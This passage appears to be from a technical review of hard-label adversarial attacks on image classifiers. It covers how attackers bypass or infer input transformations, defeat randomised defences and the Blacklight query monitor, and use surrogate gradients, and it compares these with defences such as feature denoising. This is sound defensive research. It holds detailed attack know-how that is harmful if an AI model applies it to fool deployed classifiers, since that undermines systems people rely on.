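The same arithmetic works for real pictures. A common crop reduces pictures from 256 × 256 pixels to 224 × 224, so an evenly spread perturbation is 256/224 = 1.14 times as long as it needs to be. Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks unaware of the crop produced perturbations 8% to 16% longer. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 224 × 224 keeps about one pixel in 21, which should lengthen perturbations by a factor of 4.6. HopSkipJump's perturbations had a mean length of 16.5 when the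 attack ignored the resizing and 3.7 when it accounted for it, a factor of 4.5.

### Attacks that use the transformation

If the system accepts pictures of any size, an attacker can avoid cropping and resizing altogether. The Bypassing Attack has three steps:

1. The attacker crops or resizes the picture exactly as the system would.
2. An ordinary hard-label attack runs on the small picture. The system leaves a picture of the right size unchanged, so every change reaches the network.
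3. The attacker finds the full-size picture closest to the original that the system would turn into the small adversarial example.

For a crop, the third step just puts the original border back. For resizing, each pixel of the small picture is a weighted average of pixels in the large one, so a matrix $M$ describes the whole operation. The closest full-size picture is then

$$x' = x + M^{+}(x'_s - x_s)$$

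where $x$ is the original, $x_s$ is its small version, $x'_s$ is the small adversarial example, and $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which gives the shortest perturbation with the required effect. Suppose $M$ averages two pixels and the result has to rise by 0.1. Raising both pixels by 0.1 has a length of 0.14, while raising one of them by 0.2 has a length of 0.2, so the formula raises both.

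Quantising and JPEG compression leave gaps between their possible outputs, so an attack can't take small steps from one transformed picture to the next. For these, Sitawarin and colleagues built the Biased-Gradient Attack, which changes how HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's normal:

1. The attacker adds a random probe to the current picture and applies the transformation before submitting the result.
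2. The attack adds up the changes that remain after the transformation, instead of the original probes. Directions that the transformation erases therefore drop out of the estimate.
3. A smooth approximation of the transformation converts the estimate into changes to the untransformed picture, much as BPDA does for a white-box attacker.

### What each transformation costs

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked an ImageNet ResNet-18 on 1,000 test images, using 5,000 queries per image. The table gives HopSkipJump's mean L2 distances, where lower means a stronger attack. The aware attack is the Bypassing Attack for cropping and resizing, and the Biased-Gradient Attack for the other transformations. "Tuned" means the best of several settings.

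| Transformation | Untargeted, unaware, default settings | Untargeted, unaware, tuned | Untargeted, aware, tuned | Targeted, unaware, tuned | Targeted, aware, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.6 | – | 32.2 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 38.2 | 32.9 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest | 28.5 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 153.4 | 33.3 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | – | 25.5 | 6.0 | 188.4 | 50.3 |
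| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | – | 20.6 | 4.5 | 171.6 | 40.6 |
| Quantise, 8 bits | 29.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 45.6 | 33.9 |
| Quantise, 6 bits | 30.4 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 48.2 | 34.2 |
| Quantise, 4 bits | 32.3 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 63.7 | 39.3 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 31.9 | 32.5 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 29.6 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 63.2 | 29.2 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 63.2 | 25.1 |

The sevenfold loss is the increase from 3.7 to 28.5 under nearest-neighbour resizing. HopSkipJump's default settings produce the 28.5, and tuning them reduces the factor to 4.5.

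An attacker who knows about the resizing still needs a larger perturbation for bilinear than for nearest-neighbour resizing, because each pixel in the resized image is an average of four original pixels and the attacker has to change all four. With equal weights, this would double the perturbation's L2 length, but the measured increase is a factor of 1.6.

The attacker who knew about the transformation found shorter perturbations against the network with JPEG compression at quality 60 than against the network alone (1.5 compared with 3.6). JPEG rounds the picture's frequency components, so it may magnify some changes, as other quantisers do. Compression may also move some pictures closer to the decision boundary before the attack begins.

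Even 8-bit rounding, which is standard in ordinary image files, raised HopSkipJump's distance to 29.1 with default settings. Tuning one constant, $\gamma$, cut this to 5.0. Sitawarin and colleagues call $\gamma$ the update step size, but its default of 10 matches the standard probe length in HopSkipJump's original experiments, so it probably scales the probes. Under 4-bit rounding, raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 10,000 cut the unaware attack's distance from 32.3 to 11.2. The same increase made no difference when the attack bypassed nearest-neighbour resizing and worked directly on the network. This supports the explanation that HopSkipJump's probes are too short to cross a quantiser's thresholds, although these tests used L2 and the 2020 failures occurred under L-infinity.

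More queries don't make up for not knowing the transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from fewer dimensions, with 500 to 50,000 queries. Its distance stopped falling after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware version's distance stayed larger than the aware version's. Knowing the transformation also reduced QEBA's distance on two newer networks, by a factor of about four on an EfficientNetV2 with resizing and about two on a DeiT3 transformer with JPEG.

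For bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels, the Bypassing Attack ended at a larger distance than the unaware attack (6.1 against 5.1), because it minimises distance in the resized image instead of the original. The Biased-Gradient Attack reached 3.4. Systems that chain several transformations were harder still to attack. With resizing, cropping and 8-bit rounding together, making targeted QEBA aware of the transformations lowered its distance only from 122.4 to 97.9, compared with 19.1 for the model alone. The claim that aware attacks do as well as attacks on the model alone therefore holds for many single transformations but not for this chain.

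An earlier attack, from *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022), also accounts for scaling. It nearly matched the newer attacks on untargeted nearest-neighbour resizing, at 3.9, but did worse than them in the targeted test, at 112.6. None of these experiments included RayS or Sign Flip.

### Guessing the transformation from labels

An attacker who doesn't know the transformation can guess it and test the guess. Sitawarin and colleagues start from two pictures with different labels and repeatedly mix or average them, keeping the labels different. After about 40 queries, the two pictures differ in one pixel by one brightness level out of 255. They form an unstable pair because almost any further change that reaches the network pushes both pictures to the same side of the boundary.

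An attacker who guesses that the system crops pictures to 224 by 224 pixels can test this by taking two pictures that received different labels, scrambling the border outside that area in both, and submitting them again. If the guess is right, the network receives the same two pictures as before, so the labels still differ. If the system keeps a larger area, some scrambled pixels reach the network and the two labels will probably agree. If it keeps a smaller area, the labels don't change either, so the attacker can find the exact size by binary search.

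On models hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the method needed an average of 52 queries to identify the crop and 70 to identify the JPEG quality. Finding an arbitrary resizing took 632 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 543, but only 49 when the attacker tried common sizes first. The attacker has to identify the transformation only once and can then attack any number of pictures. However, the true transformation must be on the attacker's list of guesses, and the system must apply it the same way each time. If the transformation is random, the labels of an unstable pair could change even when the guess is right.

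### Randomised defences in a 2019 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Two of the attacks were hard-label, the Boundary Attack and the evolutionary attack, and both were tested under the L2 norm. The perturbation limit was 1.0 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they divided the L2 norm by $\sqrt{d}$ to allow for different image sizes and set the limit at $\sqrt{0.001}$, about 0.032.

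The randomised defences resisted both hard-label attacks best in most cases. On CIFAR-10, the most resistant was random self-ensemble (RSE), which adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, the most resistant were random resizing and padding, and RandMix, which adds randomness to the input. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction also did somewhat better than no defence, but bit-depth reduction lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 78.0% to 61.8%.

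Dong and colleagues attribute the randomised defences' success to unpredictable labels and scores, which mislead the attacker's estimates. Their CIFAR-10 figures for other attacks, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, support this:

| Attack | RSE, robust accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NES (score-based) | 79.7% | 65.5% |
| SPSA (score-based) | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| NAttack (score-based) | 48.6% | 48.6% |
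| BIM (white-box) | 23.5% | 48.3% |

NES and SPSA estimate gradients from random samples, while BIM, which is similar to PGD, here averaged the gradients over the random noise. RSE looked stronger than adversarial training under NES and SPSA but was much weaker under BIM, so most of its apparent advantage came from the difficulty NES and SPSA have with noise. The hard-label results should be read with the same caution, because both attacks also did worse than Sign Flip on quantised inputs.

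### Why one wrong answer ruins a binary search

Suppose a line runs from the original picture, at 0, to an adversarial example, at 1, and crosses the boundary at 0.55. A binary search tries 0.5, gets the original label and moves on to 0.75. The picture there is adversarial, but noise makes the system return the original label. The search then continues only between 0.75 and 1, so even if every later answer is correct, it will end at 0.75, well away from the boundary. A false answer at 0.5 would be worse, because the search would end at 0.5 with a picture that isn't adversarial.

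If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, a search with ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one error. Taking the majority of three answers at each point reduces this to 7% but triples the number of queries. Wrong answers affect the estimate of the boundary's normal less. Flipping 5% of the probe labels weakens the average signal by 10%, which about 23% more probes offset.

In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured how randomly changing labels affects HopSkipJump on MNIST. With 5% of labels changed, the attack's median distance (the L2 length divided by $\sqrt{d}$) rose from 0.006 to 0.022, and with 10% to 0.036. Taking a majority vote over three queries reduced these distances to 0.007 and 0.013. PopSkipJump, their noise-aware version of HopSkipJump, stayed at 0.006 with about 1.4 times as many queries as HopSkipJump, less than half the number used with majority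 voting.

### How PopSkipJump handles noise

PopSkipJump assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the search line:

$$p(x) = \nu + (1 - 2\nu)\,\sigma\big(s(x - z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the position on the line, $z$ is the boundary, $s$ is the steepness of the curve, $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\nu$ is the share of labels that are wrong even far from the boundary. Each round has three steps:

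1. The attack keeps a probability for every combination of $z$, $s$ and $\nu$. It submits the picture whose label should be most informative, updates the probabilities, and stops when another search query would save less than one probe later.
2. From the estimated noise it calculates how many probes it needs to match the accuracy HopSkipJump would have without noise.
3. It sends the probes and steps along the estimated normal, as HopSkipJump does.

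PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes, about 1,700 times the length given by HopSkipJump's formula on CIFAR-10. Near the boundary of a noisy model, a tiny probe hardly changes the probability of either label, so the returned label is close to a coin toss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the longer probes did no harm on noise-free networks.

The PopSkipJump paper tests its attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against dropout (which switches off random parts of the network), random noise on the input, and random cropping and resizing. After the same number of rounds, PopSkipJump's adversarial images were about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump produced on the same network without the defence. The paper concludes that these defences add almost no robustness against hard-label attacks.

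That conclusion doesn't account for the number of queries, which could reach a million per picture at high noise levels, so a service that limits queries could still benefit from noise. The distances also make the attack look slightly better than it is, because PopSkipJump can return a picture just on the wrong side of the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the model's true probabilities, which a real attacker wouldn't have, to move each result onto the boundary before measuring it.

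### Adding noise only when the network is unsure

Noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2024) limits this loss by transforming a picture only if the network's highest class probability is below a threshold $\tau$. Most ordinary pictures score well above $\tau$ and pass through unchanged. A hard-label attacker keeps triggering the defence because the attack has to work near the decision boundary, where the two leading classes have equal probabilities of at most 50%.

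They tested this with 20,000 queries and an L2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured robust accuracy only on pictures that the undefended network classified correctly, so it equals one minus the attack success rate. On CIFAR-10, adding a little noise to every picture gave 94% clean accuracy and 53% robust accuracy under PopSkipJump. Adding the same noise only below $\tau = 0.97$ kept clean accuracy at 94% and raised robust accuracy to 62%.

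Zimmer and colleagues report gains of up to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, but their detailed CIFAR-100 results show gains of about 8. Each robust accuracy comes from 100 images, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, and the largest gain out of dozens of settings tends to be partly luck. Some results also vary widely. For example, with light JPEG compression on CIFAR-100, raising $\tau$ from 0.6 to 0.7 increased robust accuracy from 47% to 90% under SurFree, a hard-label attack that follows the boundary's geometry. Clean accuracy stayed at 58%, so such a small change in the defence is unlikely to explain the jump.

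The same study compared defences at about 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under PopSkipJump, the selective defence kept 43% robust accuracy with random cropping, compared with 37% when it cropped every picture. An adversarially trained network kept 83%. RSE, which had done well in the 2019 benchmark, kept only 20%, although the L2 budget was three times larger in this study. Parametric noise injection, another randomised defence, adds noise to the network's weights during training. It kept 98% at a lower clean accuracy of 84%, but without a white-box test on the same network, it's hard to tell whether this result is due to the defence or to a failure of the attack.

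PopSkipJump clearly failed on ImageNet, where an undefended ResNet-50 kept 97% robust accuracy against 40,000 queries and an L2 budget of 21. HopSkipJump had needed a mean distance of only 3.6 with 5,000 queries on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18. The ImageNet test therefore can't show whether selective noise helps.

Zimmer and colleagues didn't design an attack against their own defence. PopSkipJump assumes one smooth curve along each search line, but in their defence the noise switches on abruptly at the threshold. An attack that models this abrupt change might do better.

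### Work from 2026

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) presents fixed and random versions of a defence against score-based attacks. It recommends against the random version because an attacker can adapt to it. More extreme settings increase the resources such an attack needs but don't prevent it, much as noise raises PopSkipJump's query count.

If noise and unknown transformations mainly increase the number of queries an attacker needs, a defender gains more from them by also limiting or monitoring queries. Stateful defences monitor queries by comparing each new one with earlier ones to spot an attack in progress. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their attack evaded one such defence, Blacklight, every time. The attack flips blocks of signs as RayS does, but it chooses its starting signs from the picture's frequency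 pattern, which takes no queries, and keeps coherent regions together when it flips them. They report higher success rates than earlier hard-label attacks, especially with few queries, on both standard and adversarially trained models.

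## Feature denoising and the remaining gap on ImageNet

Rounding and JPEG compression can erase some of an attacker's changes before the picture reaches the network. Feature denoising tries to erase them inside the network, and it leaves the gradients usable. In 2020, it was the defence on which hard-label attacks fell furthest behind PGD, which uses gradients. PGD fooled a feature-denoising ImageNet network on 88.0% of pictures, while Sign Flip, the better of two hard-label attacks, fooled it on 51.3%.

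### The denoising block

A feature map records how strongly one learned filter responds at each position in an image. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared these maps for clean and perturbed images. In one example, a small perturbation made a ResNet-50 mistake a digital clock for a space heater, and the feature map became active in regions unrelated to the clock. They treat this extra activity as noise, though they concede it is hard to measure.

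Their denoising block has three parts:

1. A non-local mean replaces the features at each position with a weighted average of the features at all positions.
2. A 1×1 convolution mixes the averaged features at each position, using learned weights and ignoring neighbouring positions.
3. A residual connection adds the result to the features that entered the block.

The non-local mean is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

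where $x_i$ is the list of features at position $i$, $f$ is the weight that position $j$ receives, and $C(x)$ rescales the sum. In the version that worked best, $f(x_i, x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^\top \phi(x_j)/\sqrt{c}}$, where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned linear functions and $c$ is the number of features at each position. $C(x)$ is the sum of the weights, so the calculation is the same as self-attention in a transformer.

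Suppose three positions show the same object and two show background. A feature should equal 1.0 on the object and 0 on the background, but an attacker has raised it to 1.6 at one object position. If the average computed for that position uses a weight of 0.3 for each object position and 0.05 for each background position, the result is $0.3 \times (1.6 + 1.0 + 1.0) = 1.08$. An unweighted average of all five positions would give 0.72, removing part of the signal along with the noise.

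The residual connection lets the noisy features through, so the block never removes the noise completely, but training failed without this connection. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. Xie and colleagues also tried a block with only the convolution and the residual connection, which did worse under PGD than every version with a denoising operation, including a simple average over 3×3 positions. The extra weights alone therefore don't explain the improvement.

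### Robust accuracy against targeted attacks

Xie and colleagues added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152 and trained it adversarially. The training attack took 30 PGD steps toward a chosen wrong class, with an L-infinity budget of 16 brightness levels (about 0.063 on a 0-to-1 scale). They tested the network with the same budget on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target class. A picture counted as robust only if its label stayed correct, so any wrong label was a failure, even if it wasn't the target class.

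| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The denoising blocks raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points under 2,000-step PGD, but they also raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, PGD broke 37.1% without the blocks and 34.8% with them, so most of the protection comes from adversarial training. The number of attack steps affects measured robust accuracy more than the blocks do, since a 10-step test overstates the denoising network's robust accuracy by 13 points.

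A network with denoising blocks also won the defence track of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. The score was the percentage of pictures that a network classified correctly under all 48 attacks submitted by other entrants, with a budget of 32 brightness levels. The winner scored 50.6% and the runner-up 40.8%.

### The Sign Flip test

Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked a feature-denoising network in 2020 with up to 100,000 queries per picture. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

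| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (hard-label) | 44.0% | 13,151 | 23,866 |
| Sign Flip (hard-label) | 51.3% | 7,848 | 18,616 |
| PGD (white-box) | 88.0% | – | – |

The paper's text puts PGD "around 31%" ahead of Sign Flip, but the success rates in its table differ by 36.7 percentage points. Sign Flip's success rate was 58% of PGD's, compared with 82% against adversarial training and 88% against TRADES on CIFAR-10.

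PGD's 88.0% success rate is hard to reconcile with the results of Xie and colleagues. In their test, 100 targeted steps lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 45.5%, a success rate of about 30% even if every new error counts as a success. The PGD attack in the Sign Flip paper must have had an easier task, either because any wrong label counted or because the budget was larger. The paper's main text gives neither the goal nor the budget for this test. An untargeted attack is the more likely explanation, since PGD can then move towards whichever wrong class is closest.

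Without the budget, the gap is also harder to compare with those on CIFAR-10. Both attacks would fail on nearly every image at a tiny budget and succeed at a huge one, so the gap in percentage points can be wide only at budgets in between, where PGD's perturbations fit and Sign Flip's slightly larger ones don't. Part of the difference between the two datasets may therefore come from the budget.

### What 150,528 coordinates cost an attacker

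An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Sign Flip's 112 by 112 grid reduces them to 37,632, so flipping 0.1% of the signs changes 38 of them, compared with three on CIFAR-10.

Suppose again that 40% of the signs disagree with those of a strong adversarial perturbation. Three random flips improve the match about 35% of the time. With 38 flips, at least 20 have to hit wrong signs, and the chance of that is only about 8%. (Enlarging the grid to full size turns each flip into a small patch of flips, so this treats each patch as one coordinate.)

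Flipping fewer signs at a time improves the match more often but corrects fewer signs each time it does. An attacker who could see whether each batch of flips improved the match, and kept only those that did, would gain an average of 0.48 correct signs per query with three flips and 0.30 with 38. The average gain peaks at about 0.52 with seven or nine flips, whatever the size of the picture. Reducing the share of wrong signs from 40% to 30% means correcting 307 signs on CIFAR-10 and 3,763 on the ImageNet grid, which takes about 590 and 7,200 queries respectively at the peak rate. Sign Flip needs more queries because a label doesn't reveal whether the match improved, and because it uses half its queries to shrink the perturbation.

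Attacks that estimate a direction from random probes have a similar problem. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, worked out how accurate Sign-OPT's estimate is when its probes are perpendicular to one another. Let $\gamma$ be the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true gradient, so that 1 is a perfect estimate and 0 is useless. With $q$ probes and $d$ coordinates, its expected value is

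$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma] = \sqrt{q}\,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma((d+1)/2)\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. With 200 probes, this gives 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.029 on ImageNet. An attacker would need 9,800 probes on ImageNet to match the CIFAR-10 estimate, and would have to pay that price at every step.

Input size alone can't explain the gap, however, because Sign Flip fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on nearly every image of the same size, using far fewer queries. An undefended network probably makes errors in so many directions that the attacker only has to match one of them roughly. Adversarial training removes many of these errors, so the attacker needs a closer match, which takes many queries on a large image.

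### Too few queries, a poor search or too little information

HopSkipJump and Sign Flip had the same query limit and saw the same kind of output from the feature-denoising network, but Sign Flip's success rate was 7.3 percentage points higher. On the images that HopSkipJump broke, Sign Flip needed a median of 5,478 queries, compared with 13,151 for HopSkipJump. The search method therefore matters, and an attack that searches better than Sign Flip might close more of the gap.

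Sign Flip's query counts also suggest that it was still improving when it reached the limit of 100,000 queries. Half of its successes, or 25.7% of the pictures, came within 7,848 queries. The other half came after that, so each further doubling of the queries added about 7 percentage points on average. At that pace, Sign Flip would need about 3.8 million queries to match PGD's success rate, and probably more because the remaining pictures are harder. Doubling the limit to 200,000 would help but leave most of the gap.

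It is harder to separate a lack of queries from a lack of information, because an attacker can make up for the information missing from labels by using more queries. With enough of them, the attacker can estimate a gradient as accurately as desired. Each answer provides at most one bit, so 100,000 queries provide at most 100,000 bits. That is less than one bit for each of the 150,528 signs in a full-size ImageNet perturbation, and about 33 bits for each sign on CIFAR-10. An attacker doesn't need to learn every sign, because many sign vectors work and neighbouring signs tend to agree, but PGD gets all of them from a single gradient.

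Two experiments on the denoising network would help separate the causes. Restricting PGD to the 112 by 112 grid would show how many adversarial examples Sign Flip can't reach however long it runs. Running Sign Flip with the same query limit, but accepting or rejecting flips according to the network's scores, would show how much having only labels weakens the attack.

### Borrowing a direction from a surrogate

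An attacker can also get some of the missing information from the gradients of a surrogate network. Ma and colleagues' attack, Prior-OPT, adds surrogates to Sign-OPT. Like Sign-OPT, it looks for the direction $\theta$ in which the distance to the boundary, $g(\theta)$, is shortest. With one surrogate, each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker finds the surrogate's boundary along the current direction and computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin there. This gradient is proportional to the slope of the surrogate's own distance function. It gives a direction $p$, called the prior, and uses no queries to the target.
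2. The attack draws 199 random directions, makes them perpendicular to $p$ and to one another, and tests each with a single query, as Sign-OPT does. Adding or subtracting them according to the answers gives one combined direction, $v$.
3. Binary searches on the target measure how much the distance changes along $p$ and along $v$. These changes set the weight of each direction:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(\theta + \sigma p) - g(\theta)}{\sigma}\, p + \frac{g(\theta + \sigma v) - g(\theta)}{\sigma}\, v$$

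Here $p$ and $v$ have length 1 and $\sigma$ is a small number. The attack then moves $\theta$ against $\hat{g}$.

The measured weights limit the harm from a bad surrogate. If the prior is unrelated to the target's gradient, the distance hardly changes along $p$, so the prior gets little weight. Even a weak resemblance helps on a large image. If the prior's cosine with the true gradient is 0.1, the formulas of Ma and colleagues give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.104 on ImageNet, compared with 0.029 without the prior. Sign-OPT would need about 2,560 probes to reach the same cosine.

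A simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, skips the extra binary searches and gives every direction the same weight. This saves queries but makes poor use of a good prior. Even if the surrogate's gradient matched the target's exactly, the combined estimate would have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$ with it.

### Large gains under L2, fewer under L-infinity

Ma and colleagues ran untargeted L2 attacks on undefended networks, using 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives mean L2 distances. ViT, Swin and ConViT are transformers. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and they turned it into a classifier by comparing each image with 1,000 class names. The attacks used one set of five surrogates against ResNet-101 and another against the transformers.

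| Attack | ResNet-101 | ViT | Swin | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 5.16 | 5.64 | 10.64 | – |
| Tangent Attack | 5.24 | 5.67 | 10.51 | – |
| Sign-OPT | 4.75 | 4.57 | 9.90 | 35.71 |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 as surrogate | 2.16 | 5.20 | 9.63 | 18.15 |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | – | 3.61 | 4.90 | 10.43 |
| Prior-OPT, five surrogates | 1.61 | – | 2.58 | 5.74 |

Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT share the same basic search and had the same query limit, so the difference in their results comes mostly from the surrogate's information. On ResNet-101, one surrogate cut the distance by more than half. On CLIP, five surrogates raised the success rate from 19.4% to 89.8%, where success meant an L2 distance below 12.27.

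The surrogate has to resemble the target. A ResNet-50 barely helped against Swin and made the attack worse against ViT, probably because the extra binary searches used more queries than a poor prior saved. The target's labels also remain essential. In a targeted test on another transformer, GC ViT, a version that followed only the ResNet-50's gradient succeeded on 2.3% of images after 20,000 queries. Adding the random directions raised this to 60.5%. Sign-OPT without a surrogate reached 61.2%, so a single surrogate gave no lasting advantage in the targeted attack.

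Starting Prior-OPT from a direction that PGD finds on the surrogate mainly saves queries early in the attack. On ResNet-101, it raised the success rate after 1,000 queries from 42.0% to 94.6%. After 10,000 queries, the mean distance was almost the same with or without the PGD start.

The Tangent Attack (Ma et al., 2021) changes the search and uses no surrogate. Like HopSkipJump, it steps away from a boundary point and then returns towards the original image. It chooses the step so that the line back to the original is tangent to a sphere centred on the boundary point, with the step length as its radius. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), the boundary is the vertical line through (3, 0), the attack has reached (3, 4), and the step length is 2. HopSkipJump steps perpendicular to the boundary, to (5, 4), and meets the boundary again at a distance of 3.84 from the original. The Tangent Attack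 steps to about (3.99, 2.26) and meets it at a distance of 3.45.

This advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the 2025 test. In targeted attacks on ViT, the Tangent Attack was ahead of HopSkipJump after 5,000 queries, with a mean distance of 20.5 against 23.9. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 8.6 and 8.9. Both attacks estimate the boundary's normal from random probes, and a better step can't make up for a poor estimate.

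Surrogates helped much less under L-infinity, the norm used in the feature-denoising tests. On ViT, Prior-OPT with two surrogates was ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries, with a mean distance of 0.217 against 0.302. After 10,000 queries it was behind, at 0.106 against 0.064, while Prior-Sign-OPT was about level with Sign-OPT at 0.065. One likely reason Prior-OPT fell behind is that it keeps the sizes of the surrogate's gradient coordinates. Uneven sizes suit an L2 attack but leave much of an L-infinity budget unused. The comparison leaves out RayS, the strongest attack under L-infinity in Chen and Gu's ImageNet tests.

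HopSkipJump's success rate of only about 20% on Inception-v3 in 2020 remains unexplained. In these experiments, Ma and colleagues measured 81.1% on the same model under L2, having switched off a reduced-precision mode on their graphics cards because it caused large errors. The norm and limits differ from those of 2020, but the result makes it less likely that large image size alone makes HopSkipJump fail.

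### Newer attacks on robust ImageNet networks

Ma and colleagues also ran untargeted L2 attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50s. Their surrogates were other adversarially trained ResNet-50s, one trained with an L2 budget of 3 and the others with L-infinity budgets of 4/255 or 8/255. Prior-OPT with two of these surrogates outperformed every other hard-label attack they tried. This agrees with Djilani and colleagues' finding that robust surrogates work much better for attacking robust targets.

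The test favoured the attacker, whose surrogates had the same design and the same kind of defence as the target. Ma and colleagues compared Prior-OPT only with other hard-label attacks, so the results show progress among those attacks but not how close these attacks come to PGD. Their defended targets used adversarial training or TRADES, not feature denoising.

Attacks that use surrogate gradients do work against feature denoising to some extent. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports transfer attacks on the denoising ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues released. With a budget of 20/255, a combination of three standard transfer methods succeeded on 48.3% of images, and adding the paper's own method raised this to 50.7%. The paper attributes the small gain to the denoising blocks and to the large training budget of 16/255,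 which may have smoothed the decision boundary. These rates seem close to Sign Flip's 51.3%, but the budgets may differ. The denoising network also misclassifies about 35% of unaltered ImageNet images, which would inflate a transfer attack's success rate if the test counted them.

Better searches can also help without a surrogate. The 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues minimises the same distance as RayS, so its reported improvement on adversarially trained models must come from how it chooses signs. It is therefore a good candidate for a new test on feature denoising, with PGD run on the same images under the same L-infinity budget.
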